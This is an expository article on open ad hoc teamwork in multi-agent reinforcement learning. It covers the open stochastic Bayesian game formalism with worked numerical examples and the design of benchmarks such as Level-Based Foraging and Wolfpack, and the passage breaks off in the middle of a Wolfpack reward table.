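# Open ad hoc teamwork: the problem and the environments used to test it

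## What open ad hoc teamwork is

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has never met, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. In open ad hoc teamwork, those partners can also join and leave during the task. Researchers study it mostly in small simulated games, where programs control the players and a score measures how well the team did. They have larger situations in mind, such as rescue robots from different developers meeting for the first time at an earthquake site, or a car whose neighbours on the road keep changing.

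Suppose two agents move about a grid collecting objects, and they can lift an object only if the agents standing next to it have enough combined strength. The agent being trained has strength 1 and its partner has strength 2. A heavy object five steps to the east needs strength 3 and is worth 3 points. A light object two steps to the west needs strength 1 and is worth 1 point. Both agents set off east. After three steps the partner disappears without warning, and the remaining agent can't lift the heavy object alone. It can turn back for the light object, or continue east and wait in case another strong agent appears. The better choice depends on whether another agent will come, how soon, and how it will behave, none of which the remaining agent knows.

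### Policies, returns and best responses

An agent, in this field, is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. As Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, describe it, the agent observes the current state, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Most papers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward r arriving t steps after the start counts as γᵗr:

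return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the episode ends as soon as somebody lifts an object. Lifting the heavy object with the partner at step five gives a return of 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77, while going straight for the light one gives 0.9², or 0.81, so the agent should head east if the partner stays. If the partner leaves after three steps and nobody replaces it, an agent that turns round at once reaches the light object at step eight and gets about 0.43. Heading east is therefore better only if the chance of that departure is below roughly 72 percent, so a possible change in the team affects the right decision before any change has happened.

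The designer trains and tests one agent, the learner, which many papers call the ego agent. The other agents are its teammates. Each teammate follows a rule, called its type, that is hidden from the learner. For example, the software library *JaxAHT* (2026) includes hand-written foragers that go for objects in a fixed order, others that go for them greedily, and others that wait for a partner.

A best response is the policy that earns the highest return with a given set of teammates. It varies with the teammates, and sometimes no single policy is a best response to every set. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always picks the first object, and another always picks the second. A learner that picks the first object with probability p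 succeeds with probability 1 − p beside the first teammate and p beside the second, which averages to one half whatever p is. The best response to either teammate succeeds every time. Wang and colleagues define cooperative regret as the best response's return minus the learner's.

The learner can do nothing about this in a single round, but over a hundred rounds it can watch the first pick and get the other ninety-nine right. Wang and colleagues let the learner base its actions on the whole history of states and actions, because a single moment is not enough to tell types apart.

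### Training one agent and training a team

The more common way to get agents to cooperate is to train them together, which is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe two ways this differs from ad hoc teamwork. Joint training assumes control over a whole set of agents, while ad hoc teamwork assumes control over only the learner. Joint training also assumes that an agent will work only with the agents it trained with.

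The game with two objects shows why the second assumption matters. A pair that trains together may settle on a convention in which agent A takes the first object and agent B the second. A pair from another training run may settle on the reverse. Each pair always succeeds, but if A from the first run is paired with B from the second, both reach for the first object and fail every time. *JaxAHT* notes more generally that teams that train together often converge on arbitrary conventions, which break down with new partners.

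*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions, each a little less strict than its name suggests.

- **No prior coordination.** The learner can't assign roles or train with its teammates before the task begins. It may still know something about them, from an expert who has met them or from general models of how agents behave in that task. The teammates may know one another well.
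- **No control over teammates.** The learner can't rewrite their policies or the rules of the environment. Its actions can influence what they do, and they may be learning too, by methods it doesn't know.
- **Collaborative teammates.** Everyone shares a common objective. A teammate may have goals of its own on top, like a midfielder with a bonus for assists, so long as these don't conflict with the common one.

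A teammate can be collaborative but incompetent, so formal statements of the problem usually also require a minimum level of competence. Wang and colleagues require that every test teammate can reach some minimum return when it plays with its best response. Without that condition, a low score could be due to a poor learner or to a teammate that no learner could do well with.

Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive the same reward. Researchers usually test it by pairing an agent with agents from a separately trained population. In practice, shared reward does little to distinguish the two problems, since *JaxAHT* and *ROTATE* also define ad hoc teamwork with one shared team reward. Readers comparing results under the two names will learn more from where the test partners came from than from the reward.

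### History up to 2020

Accounts of the origin of ad hoc teamwork vary. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) credits Bowling and McCracken with introducing the idea in 2005, while *Shapley Machine* (2025) begins its list of formal models with repeated matrix games (small payoff tables played over and over) with a single teammate. The name and the research programme took hold with *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. The paper opens with a cyclist who has fallen in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help, without knowing who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast. Another example is pick-up soccer, where a good player works out within minutes what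 the team lacks.

They also proposed a test for comparing two candidates. The evaluator draws a task, then draws a team of at least two agents from a pool of potential teammates, making sure that the team can reach a minimum expected score. The evaluator removes one member at random, puts each candidate in the empty place in turn, and records the team's score with each. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that kind of task.

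In this procedure, Stone and colleagues assume that the candidates know the pool of possible teammates but not which members they will get. "Previously unknown" can therefore mean an unknown draw from a known list, although the pool may also be infinite and defined only by limits such as a top speed. The evaluation that *JaxAHT* describes as standard is stricter, because it takes the test teammates from a set held out of training. Stone and colleagues list the number of teammates among the things that can differ between situations, but once a team is drawn, it stays together until the task is over.

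Early theoretical work involved little uncertainty. In a study by Stone and Kraus that the 2010 paper summarises, two agents take turns at a slot machine with three arms. The more capable agent knows each arm's average payoff and can pull any of them. Its partner can reach only the two worse arms and always pulls the one with the best average so far, a rule the capable agent knows in advance. The capable agent must decide whether to take the best payoff now or pull a worse arm so that its partner sees the result.

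Later work dropped that last assumption. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the dominant approach was to list possible types, give each a starting probability, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule as the teammate acts. Suppose there are two equally likely types, and the first steps towards the nearest object 90 percent of the time, the second 30 percent. Seeing the teammate take one such step raises the probability of the first type from 50 to 75 percent, and a second step raises it to 90. The learner then uses these probabilities to plan its own actions.

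Meanwhile, a separate group of researchers was studying teams that lose members. In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (2016), Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues modeled firefighting units that run out of water or chemicals and drop out without being able to radio the others. These units may come back, but no new ones join. The researchers set ad hoc teamwork aside as only one characteristic of an open system. Research on ad hoc teamwork, in turn, still dealt almost entirely with closed teams, whose members stay the same for a whole episode.

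### What openness adds

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) brought the two lines of research together. It supplied a formal model of the open problem, the open stochastic Bayesian game, and a training method for it. Its teams are open in that agents with various fixed policies may enter or leave at any time without notice.

The learner still doesn't know its teammates' policies, as in any ad hoc team, but now the team's size and mix of types can also change, and the learner's proper role may change with them. Rahman and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has to drive differently depending on how many vehicles are nearby and how each of them drives. Evidence about teammates also becomes outdated sooner. In the Bayesian example above, if a teammate leaves after two steps, the learner's 90 percent estimate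 no longer applies, and it starts again at 50 percent with the next teammate.

Openness also multiplies the number of possible teams. With five types, there are five possible teams if the learner always has exactly one teammate, but 125 if it can have one to four, counting only how many teammates of each type are present. The learner may well meet an unseen composition, which is a combination of types that never came up in training, even though it has met every type in it. An unseen type is a different sort of novelty, a rule of behaviour absent from the training pool, and a test can be fully open without including one.

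Changes in team size also pose an engineering problem, because standard learning methods require an input of constant length. If the learner receives three numbers for each agent, say two coordinates and a strength, a team of three produces nine numbers and a team of five produces fifteen. A designer can reserve space for the largest allowed team and fill the unused places with dummy values, but this sets an artificial bound on team size, as Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLATO*.

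"Without notice" covers two situations, one considerably harder than the other. In the 2021 model, the learner observes the full state, so it gets no warning of a departure but can see it once it has happened. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' firefighting problem, a unit can't see whether its partner has left. It gradually infers this when the fire doesn't shrink as expected, though the same evidence would also fit a partner that is standing idle. The 2023 paper by Rahman and colleagues addresses this harder case by giving the learner only a partial view, so it may have to estimate whether a teammate is present.

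### Agent, task and type openness

Research on open agent systems, a broader field than ad hoc teamwork, classifies openness by what changes. In *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) distinguish agent openness, task openness and type openness. On the project site of OASYS, the research collaboration they lead, agent openness means that the set of agents changes over time because agents join, leave permanently, or leave and return. Task openness means that new tasks appear and old ones vanish. Type openness means that agents who stay in the system change their abilities or how they make decisions.

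In the foraging example, the partner's disappearance is an example of agent openness. If new kinds of object with different lifting rules began to appear halfway through, that would be task openness. If the partner stayed but its strength fell from 2 to 1, that would be type openness.

Agent openness and type openness are easy to confuse because both change the mix of abilities in the team. OASYS distinguishes them by what happens to individual agents. Under agent openness, an agent of a fixed type is replaced by another agent, while under type openness the same agent changes type. The distinction matters to a learner because it has no history for a newcomer, whereas its history for a teammate that has changed type is now misleading. Rahman and colleagues' 2021 experiments involve agent openness but not type openness, since they assume that a teammate keeps one type from when it enters until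 it leaves. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 2019 method by Ravula and colleagues for the reverse case, in which teammates switch type but the team is closed.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues, who include Eck, Soh and Doshi, now use "frame openness" for changes in an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities. They note that agent openness has received the most attention of the three kinds of openness. A competition run by the same circle supports this. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026), in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, report adding a wildfire track in which the agents' firefighting range and suppressant capacity vary. Eight teams registered for the competition, but only one submitted an entry, for the ride-sharing track, which has only task openness.

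### Other meanings of "open"

Readers can tell whether a paper studies changing teams by checking whether the set of agents can change during an episode, since "open" in the title may mean something else.

"Open-ended" usually describes a process that keeps producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if there is always a later one that is harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the past makes later ones easier to predict. *ROTATE* is open-ended in this sense because it alternates between generating teammates the learner does badly with and training the learner to do better with them. Its general algorithm is titled "Open-Ended Ad Hoc Teamwork Framework". But the set of agents within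 each interaction is fixed, so its teams are closed.

"Open-world" is a vaguer term. *The Collaboration Gap* uses it for language-model agents that must work together without shared training or an agreed protocol. This is close to ad hoc teamwork, but it does not imply that the team's membership changes. Patino and colleagues use the same term for the conditions of their competition, in which agents and tasks come and go. "Open environment" is broader still. Yuan and colleagues apply it to any setting in which important factors may change. Their survey covers robustness to noise, learning from stored data and transfer between tasks, and ad hoc teamwork is one of its eleven directions.

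## Stating the problem formally

The standard model of open ad hoc teamwork is the open stochastic Bayesian game (OSBG). Rahman and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and their 2023 definition differs from the original in two places. Both changes concern what the learner can work out about teammates whose types it can't see. The model is also useful to anyone building a test, who has to decide what the learner can and can't see and what determines who is on the team.

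### The closed game behind it

The OSBG extends a model for closed teams called the stochastic Bayesian game. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) builds that model by combining stochastic games, in which the state changes as the players act, with Bayesian games, in which each player has a private type that determines how it behaves. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes the history of play as input and returns a probability for each action. The program may follow a fixed rule or learn during play.

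In the closed game, the list of players never changes. At each step, a type distribution assigns every player a type, the players act, and a separate transition function draws the next state based on the current state and the actions. The type distribution can vary with time, but it doesn't depend on the state or the players' actions.

### The pieces of the open game

A simple foraging game without movement can show how the open version works. A heavy object and a pile of light ones lie within reach of the learner, which has at most one teammate at a time. At each step, every agent present reaches for either the heavy object or a light one. The learner gets 3 points if both agents reach for the heavy object and lift it together, nothing if it reaches for the heavy object alone, and 1 point whenever it reaches for a light one. New objects immediately replace those taken.

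The 2023 definition has seven components, five of which are simple:

- S is the set of states. A state describes the situation apart from the teammates' types. Here it is just who is present.
- A is the set of actions, which all agents share for simplicity. Here they are "heavy" and "light".
- Θ is the set of types. Here there are two: haulers, who always reach for the heavy object, and pickers, who always reach for a light one.
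- N is the set of possible agents, meaning everyone who could ever take part. Here it contains agent 1, who is the learner, and agents 2 and 3. The team at any moment is a subset of N.
- γ is the discount factor.

The other two components are functions, and defining them requires a notation for the actions of a team whose size can change. If three agents are always present, a joint action is a list of three actions, such as (heavy, heavy, light). Rahman and colleagues instead use a set of pairs, each naming an agent and its action. The joint agent-action space, A_N, contains every such set in which no agent has two different actions. If agents 1 and 3 are present, one element is {(1, heavy), (3, light)}. Agent 2 is absent, so it has no pair and needs no dummy action. Each of the three agents can reach for the heavy object, reach for a light one or be absent, so A_N has 3³ = 27 elements, compared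 with 2³ = 8 joint actions for a closed team of three.

The joint agent-type space, Θ_N, has the same construction with types in place of actions. An element such as {(3, picker)} therefore carries two pieces of information: agent 3 is present, and it is a picker. (The examples here leave out the learner's own type.)

The reward function gives the learner's reward for each state and joint agent-action:

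R : S × A_N → ℝ

The OSBG has a single reward function that does not take types as an input, so a teammate's type affects the learner's reward only through the teammate's actions. In the closed game each player has its own payoffs, while in the OSBG a teammate's goals are part of its type.

The last component is the transition function:

P : S × Θ_N × A_N → Δ(S × Θ_N)

Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X. Given the current state, the current types and all agents' actions, P assigns a probability to each combination of next state and next joint agent-type. The environment then samples one of these combinations.

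Openness enters the model only through the transition function P. Each draw from P includes a joint agent-type, which specifies the agents in the next team. The team is closed if P always returns the current agents, and open if it sometimes adds or drops one. P also includes the cap on team size, since it gives zero probability to any team above the cap. Rahman and colleagues measure generalisation by testing with a higher cap than in training, which changes the transition function, so the learner faces a new game with the same rewards.

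*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) builds on a related model without hidden types, the open Dec-POMDP (a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process whose set of agents can change). *MARS-RA* (2026) attributes this model to Cohen and colleagues in 2017. Openness has the same place in it as in the OSBG, since one function draws the next state, the agents' observations and the next set of active agents together. But the designer trains all the agents, so none of them has to guess how a newcomer will behave. The OSBG is a model of ad hoc teamwork because it has a set of types, Θ, and the learner can't see which of them it is dealing with.

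### Two steps of play

Suppose a teammate who is present leaves with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise stays with the same type. When the place is empty, a newcomer fills it with probability 0.8. The newcomer is equally likely to be agent 2 or agent 3, and equally likely to be a hauler or a picker. An episode could begin like this:

| Step | Agents present | Teammates' types (hidden from the learner) | Joint agent-action | Learner's reward |
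|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | {(2, hauler)} | {(1, heavy), (2, heavy)} | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | { } | {(1, light)} | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | {(3, picker)} | {(1, heavy), (3, light)} | 0 |

The episode begins with a state and the set {(2, hauler)}, drawn jointly from a starting distribution. Both agents lift the heavy object. For the next step, P assigns probability 0.8 to {(2, hauler)} and 0.2 to the empty set. In this episode, the empty set is drawn. The learner sees that it is alone and takes a light object.

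When the place is empty, P gives probability 0.2 to each of five outcomes: nobody comes, agent 2 comes as a hauler, agent 2 comes as a picker, agent 3 comes as a hauler, or agent 3 comes as a picker. The draw is {(3, picker)}. The learner sees agent 3 but not its type. The two types are equally likely, so the learner reasonably reaches for the heavy object, but it gets nothing. It also sees agent 3 take a light object, so it now knows that agent 3 is a picker.

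*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits the transition into two factors to make explicit what the learner can observe. The first factor produces the next set of agents and the next state, which the learner observes. The second assigns those agents types, which the learner doesn't observe. If agent 3 arrives as a picker, for example, the learner observes its arrival but not its type.

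### The learner's objective

The action value of a policy is the return the learner can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows the policy afterwards. In the 2023 definition it depends on the history H, which contains all the states so far, including the current one, and everyone's past actions:

Q(H, a) = E[ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γR(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²R(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … ], given history H and learner's action a at step t

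The expectation E averages over the teammates' current types, weighting each by its probability given H. It also averages over the actions that teammates of those types choose, the learner's own later actions, and the states and teams drawn from P. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher action value for any history and action. Once the learner has the optimal policy's action values, it takes the action with the highest value.

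In the small game, the learner sees what its teammate does regardless of its own action, and its choices don't affect who comes next, so the action with the best immediate reward is also the best overall. When agent 3 arrives, reaching for the heavy object is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, and reaching for a light object is worth 1. Once agent 3 has taken a light object, the heavy object is worth 0 and a light one is still worth 1.

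### The 2021 and 2023 definitions

In the 2021 definition, the action value depends on the current state instead of the history:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … ], given s₀ = s and learner's action a

This would be enough if the state contained everything relevant to the learner, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here the teammates' types are hidden. In the small game, the state when agent 3 arrives is identical to the state one step later, since agents 1 and 3 are present in both. A policy that depends only on the state has to treat them alike. The best such policy reaches for the heavy object whenever a teammate is present, which earns an average of 1.5 points a step. A teammate stays for five steps on average, so the policy earns 7.5 points per visit before discounting. A learner that uses the history also averages 1.5 points in the first step, but after that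 it earns 3 a step beside a hauler and 1 beside a picker. That averages 2 points a step, for a total of 9.5 per visit. The 2021 formula also doesn't specify the teammates' types in the first step, and the expected return depends on them.

The other change is in the transition function. The 2021 version has no current types among its inputs:

P : S × A_N → Δ(S × Θ_N)

This makes it hard to express a teammate that keeps its type. Suppose haulers occasionally take a light object by mistake. If the only teammate present has just taken a light object, P receives the same input whether that teammate is a hauler or a picker. P must therefore assign the same probability of being a hauler at the next step in both cases, so it can't guarantee that a hauler stays a hauler and a picker stays a picker. Yet Rahman and colleagues assumed in 2021 that each teammate's type is fixed for as long as the teammate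 is present. Tying each agent in N permanently to one type would solve this, but the learner can see which agent is which, so a learner that knew the game would immediately know every agent's type.

Adding current types to the inputs of P solves this, since a staying teammate can then keep its type from one step to the next. The type is not visible, but because it persists, past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour, which is why the action value is based on history.

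The flaw in the 2021 definition probably had little effect on the 2021 experiments. The method they tested, Graph-based Policy Learning, already used a neural network with memory to estimate types from behaviour over many steps, so the learner's actions did depend on history. The 2023 definition in effect describes what the method already did. But the 2023 paper presents its definition as the one from 2021, so "OSBG" in a later paper could refer to either or to a mixture. For example, Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper restates the OSBG with current types in the transition function but an action value that depends on the state. Their extension of the model assumes that, given the current agents and state, types don't depend on the types one step earlier. Taken literally, this leaves nothing to learn from watching a teammate, unless its identity or the state already reveals its type. They leave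 types that vary over time to future work, so they presumably assume constant types.

### Types that can change

The OSBG also allows a teammate to change type without leaving. For example, P could turn {(3, picker)} into {(3, hauler)} at any step. Teammates don't change type this way in the experiments, and a learner designed for fixed types may perform poorly when one does.

Bayesian updating shows why. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compute the probability that teammate j has type θ as

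Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × (probability of j's first action if its type is θ) × (probability of its second action if its type is θ) × …

where P(θ) is the probability before any evidence. In an open team with fixed types, the product starts at the step when j arrived. Now suppose agent 3 reaches for the heavy object four times, switches type and takes a light one. A hauler never takes a light object, so the product for "hauler" is zero. A picker never reaches for the heavy one, so the product for "picker" is zero too. The learner has ruled out both types, although the teammate has behaved exactly like one or the other at every step.

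Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method reweights the evidence over time so that it quickly detects when a player changes type. It played rock-paper-scissors against visitors to a science exhibition and won significantly more often than they did. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy call a type distribution pure if every player has one fixed type throughout, and mixed otherwise. They regard the pure case as normal, but cite the experiments with people as a case where a mixed distribution made sense, because a person may switch between several simple ways of playing.

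In the closed game, a type is a program with access to the whole history, so a teammate that learns can have one type from start to finish. In the 2023 OSBG, however, a teammate's policy depends only on its type, the current state and the current team, so anything else it remembers has to be part of its type. The OSBG can therefore include teammates that learn only if their types are allowed to change.

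### When the learner sees only part of the game

Rahman and colleagues' partially observable version, the PO-OSBG, adds two components to the original seven. Ω is the set of observations the learner can receive. The observation function O gives the probability of each observation for a given state and set of agents. At each step, the learner receives one observation instead of the state.

In the PO-OSBG, the learner's history contains only its own past observations and actions, instead of the past states and everyone's past actions as in the OSBG. The action value has the same form as in the OSBG, except that the learner must now average over possible states as well as possible types. Since a joint agent-type lists only the agents who are present, the learner's uncertainty about the joint type now includes uncertainty about which agents are present.

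The function O applies only to the learner. Teammates may also have a limited view, but what they can see is part of their types, so the learner doesn't know it. Rahman and colleagues justify this with the example of robots from different factories, which may carry different sensors.

Suppose a screen hides the teammate's place in the small game, and the learner can tell only whether the heavy object comes up when it pulls. In the long run, the place is empty 20 percent of the time, holds a hauler 40 percent of the time, and holds a picker the other 40 percent. If the learner pulls and nothing moves, no hauler is there, so the place is empty with probability 1/3 and holds a picker with probability 2/3. If the learner knew the place was empty, it should try the heavy object again at the next step, because a hauler arrives with probability 0.4, which makes the attempt worth 1.2 points on average,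 against 1 for a light object. If it knew a picker was there, it should take a light object, because no hauler can be there one step later. Since it knows only the probabilities, it values the heavy object at 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.4 points and takes a light one. That choice is wrong in the third of cases where the place is empty, and the learner makes it because it can't tell an absent teammate from one that is busy with something else.

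The difficulty grows quickly with the number of agents. In *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent in an open system must work out whether its peers are present before it can predict what they will do. With 20 possible teammates, there are 2²⁰ possible teams, or about a million, even before considering types. They address this by modeling only a few peers and extrapolating to the rest.

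### A checklist for openness

Four questions help to establish whether an environment is open and what its openness tests. The first decides whether it is open at all.

1. Does membership change within an episode? Some papers use "open" for teams that vary only between episodes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, study N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which several controlled agents join uncontrolled ones, and draw the team at the beginning of each interaction. By the definition used here, those teams are closed. It is also worth checking that changes really happen. In Level-Based Foraging, the grid game on which this section's example is based, an episode ends once the team has collected every object. Rahman and colleagues gave agents shorter stays there than in Wolfpack, a hunting game, because otherwise an episode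 might finish before anyone had come or gone.

2. Is the change announced? If not, the learner sees it only after the fact, as in the OSBG, or may have to infer it, as in the PO-OSBG. Timed stays complicate this. In Level-Based Foraging and Wolfpack, a teammate leaves when its time is up and can return after a waiting period. P has no clock, so the remaining times must be stored somewhere. An absent agent has no entry in the joint agent-type, so its waiting time has to be in the state, which the learner supposedly sees in full. But the inputs that Rahman and colleagues describe are things like positions and levels, with no mention of timers. Strictly speaking, then, even these "fully observable" tests hide something besides types. A learner that counts steps could still partly anticipate departures.

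3. Can newcomers differ in type? If all teammates behave alike, changes in membership test only whether the learner can handle different team sizes. Rahman and colleagues draw each newcomer's type at random from the whole pool, with equal probabilities. A replacement can therefore have the same type as the agent that left, and if the pool is the one used in training, no newcomer has an unseen type.

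4. Does the learner's own play affect the change? In formal terms, this asks whether the actions given to P alter the odds of who is present next. With timed stays they don't, and the learner can only adapt to whoever turns up. In FortAttack, a shooting game in which the learner helps to defend a fort, agents leave when an opponent shoots them, so a learner that shoots attackers early also protects its teammates. The wildfire task that Saleh Abadi and colleagues use is similar in that firefighters drop out when their suppressant runs out, and no agent can simply choose to leave. In environments like these, a learner can earn a high return by preventing changes in the team instead of adapting to them, so the number of changes it went through should be reported next to its score.

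## Choosing an environment: Level-Based Foraging, Wolfpack and FortAttack

For their 2021 test of open ad hoc teamwork, Rahman and colleagues took three existing games and let teammates come and go during play. The games came from different lines of research. Level-Based Foraging was a test for closed ad hoc teams, Wolfpack a model of conflicts between private and common interests, and FortAttack a setting in which two competing teams develop strategies against each other. Some of the changes for open teams also altered what the games test. The 2021 rules are:

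| | Level-Based Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Continuous plane, 1.6 wide and 2 high |
| Longest episode | 50 steps | 200 steps | 200 steps |
| Earlier end | The team has collected every object | None | An attacker reaches the fort or shoots the learner |
| Actions | Move in four directions, stay, collect | Move in four directions, stay | Move in four directions, rotate, shoot |
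| Learner's rewards | The level of each object it helps to collect | Twice the pack size for each capture it takes part in; −0.5 for standing beside a prey alone | +3 for each attacker it shoots; −0.1 for each shot; −3 if an attacker shoots it; −10 if an attacker reaches the fort; +10 if the defenders hold out to the end |

The team-size cap is three in training and five in testing. In FortAttack it applies to each side separately.

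### Level-Based Foraging

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed Level-Based Foraging as a simple logistics problem. Each agent and object has a whole-number level. Agents collect an object by standing in cells next to it and choosing the collect action at the same step. They succeed if their levels add up to at least the object's level.

In the original game, any four agents can together lift any object, no object lies at the edge of the grid, and no two objects lie side by side. An agent also loses 0.01 points at every step in which it doesn't collect something, which encourages speed. The open version has three objects, no time penalty, and levels drawn uniformly from 1, 2 and 3. Rahman and colleagues say they sample positions from the "available locations", so it is unclear whether they kept the placement rules. This matters to anyone rebuilding the game, because an object in a corner has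 only two neighbouring cells, so three level-1 agents could never lift a level-3 object there.

Suppose the learner and one teammate are level 1, another teammate is level 2, and the object is level 3. The level-2 agent needs only one of the others to lift the object, so the third agent is free to go elsewhere. If the level-2 agent leaves, the remaining two have a combined level of only 2 and can't lift the object. If the level-1 teammate leaves instead, the learner and the level-2 agent can still lift it. Whether losing a teammate ruins the plan therefore depends on which one leaves.

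A newcomer of any level would make the object liftable again, but the learner's role would depend on the newcomer's level. With a level-1 newcomer, all three agents have to lift. With a level-2 newcomer, the situation is the same as before the departure. A level-3 newcomer can lift the object alone.

Newcomers in foraging can differ in level, which the learner can see, and in type, which it cannot. Even a strong newcomer may be no use if it always heads for the farthest object. A learner can adapt to much of the change in its team by reading levels and ignoring past behaviour, so a good score is only partial evidence that it recognises types.

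The levels also determine how often the learner needs a teammate, and under these settings it often doesn't need one. A level-1 learner can lift a third of all objects alone, a level-2 learner two thirds, and a level-3 learner all of them. Across all combinations of levels, the learner can lift all three objects alone in four episodes out of nine. With one teammate, the pair can lift any object unless both have level 1 and the object has level 3, which happens in one case out of 27. With two teammates, the three agents can always lift any object together.

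Planning a good route also matters, whoever the teammates are. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had six people play 1,000 games each on a 10 × 10 grid with two computer-controlled teammates and eight objects. The people collected more per step than a program that knew the teammates' correct types. They also finished every game, while a version of the program without that knowledge finished about 83 percent. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's ability to plan further ahead. A learner that understands its teammates well may therefore still get a low foraging score because it plans poorly.

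### What the foraging reward measures

Every agent that helps collect an object receives a reward equal to the object's full level. The learner gets nothing for objects that its teammates collect without it, so its return can fall while the team does better.

Suppose the learner has level 1 and the objects have levels 1, 2 and 3. In one episode, the learner collects the level-3 object with a teammate and the level-1 object alone, and time runs out before anyone reaches the level-2 object. The learner's undiscounted return is 4, and the team has collected 4 of the 6 levels. In another episode, a level-3 newcomer collects the level-2 and level-3 objects alone while the learner collects the level-1 object. The team has collected all 6 levels, but the learner's return is only 1.

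The reward also doesn't depend on whether the learner's help was necessary. If a level-3 teammate is about to lift a level-3 object, a level-1 learner can step up beside it, collect at the same moment and earn 3 points, even though the team gains nothing. A learner could raise its return considerably by following strong teammates around, which would require predicting them well but wouldn't help them.

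A rough calculation suggests how much competition for objects can lower a learner's score. The three objects are together worth 6 points on average. A learner alone on the grid would average about 3.3 points by collecting every object within its strength. It would have time to do so, since no two cells are more than 14 steps apart and it has 50 steps. The best average score in the 2021 test, with up to four teammates, was 2.40. Discounting or imperfect learning could account for some of the gap, but even a perfect learner would lose points to teammates who reach objects first.

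Other papers use a different reward. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), divide each object's value among the agents who lift it:

reward for agent i = (object's level × agent i's level) / (sum of all objects' levels × sum of the lifting agents' levels)

If a level-1 learner and a level-2 teammate lift the level-3 object in the example above, the learner gets (3 × 1) / (6 × 3), or 1/6, and the teammate gets 1/3. If the agents clear the grid, their returns add up to 1. A learner that joins a strong teammate unnecessarily still earns points, but they now come out of the teammate's share. Episodes in that version last at most 25 steps. A foraging return of 0.9 could therefore be poor under one set of rules and almost impossible to beat under another.

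For open teams, the simplest remedy is to record the total level of the objects the whole team collects and report it next to the learner's return. A designer can also make this total the learner's reward, which would match the definitions of ad hoc teamwork in which the whole team shares one reward. But the learner is then rewarded for its teammates' work even if it stands still, so the evaluator needs to know how much the same team collects with an idle learner.

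*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) labels each foraging task with its grid size, number of players and number of food items, such as "15x15", "4p" and "3f". An added "c" means that all agents must collect each item together. This rule suits a closed team, but in an open team the designer has to decide whether "all" means the agents present at the start or those present now. Under the first reading, if one agent leaves, the others cannot collect any remaining item until that agent returns.

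### Wolfpack

The original Wolfpack has two wolves and one prey. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues used it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) to study situations in which what is best for one agent may not be best for both. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. The researchers changed how cooperative the wolves became by changing the radius and the bonus for hunting together. They found payoffs matching several classic dilemmas, including the stag hunt, in which each hunter chooses between a small prize it can get alone and a larger one that requires a partner.

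The open version of Wolfpack removes the option of hunting alone. A capture needs at least two hunters in cells next to the prey, and a hunter that stands there without a partner loses 0.5 points. The 2017 findings about selfish and cooperative wolves therefore don't carry over. The learner has a clear incentive to cooperate, and the hard part is predicting when a teammate will arrive and from which side.

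Each hunter in a successful pack of n earns 2n points, so the pack earns 2n² in total. Agents move only up, down, left and right, so "next to" most naturally means the four cells that share a side with the prey's cell. At most four hunters fit around a prey in the open, three at an edge and two in a corner.

| Hunters in the pack | Reward for each | Total for the pack | Where the prey can be |
|---|---|---|---|
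| 2 | 4 | 8 | Anywhere |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | Anywhere but a corner |
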